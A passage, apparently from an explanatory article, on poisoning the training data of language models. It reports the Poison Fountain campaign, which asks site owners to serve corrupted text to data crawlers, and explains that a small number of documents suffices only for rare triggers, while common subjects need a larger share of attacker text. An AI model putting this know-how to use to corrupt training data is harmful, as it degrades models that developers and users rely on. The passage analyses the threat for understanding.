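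Opponents of AI companies have also openly called for poisoning. In January 2026 the technology news site The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to feed corrupted text to the programs that collect training data. Like the artists who use Nightshade, its supporters want to make unauthorised collection costly. The article shows that the campaign exists, but not that its text has passed any developer's filters or changed a model.

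The 250-document result is weak evidence about either campaign because it applies to a trigger that clean text almost never contains. False claims about a war, or faulty examples of a common programming task, compete with a great deal of accurate text on the same subject. The attacker's share of the text therefore matters again, except on subjects so obscure that hardly anyone else has written about them.
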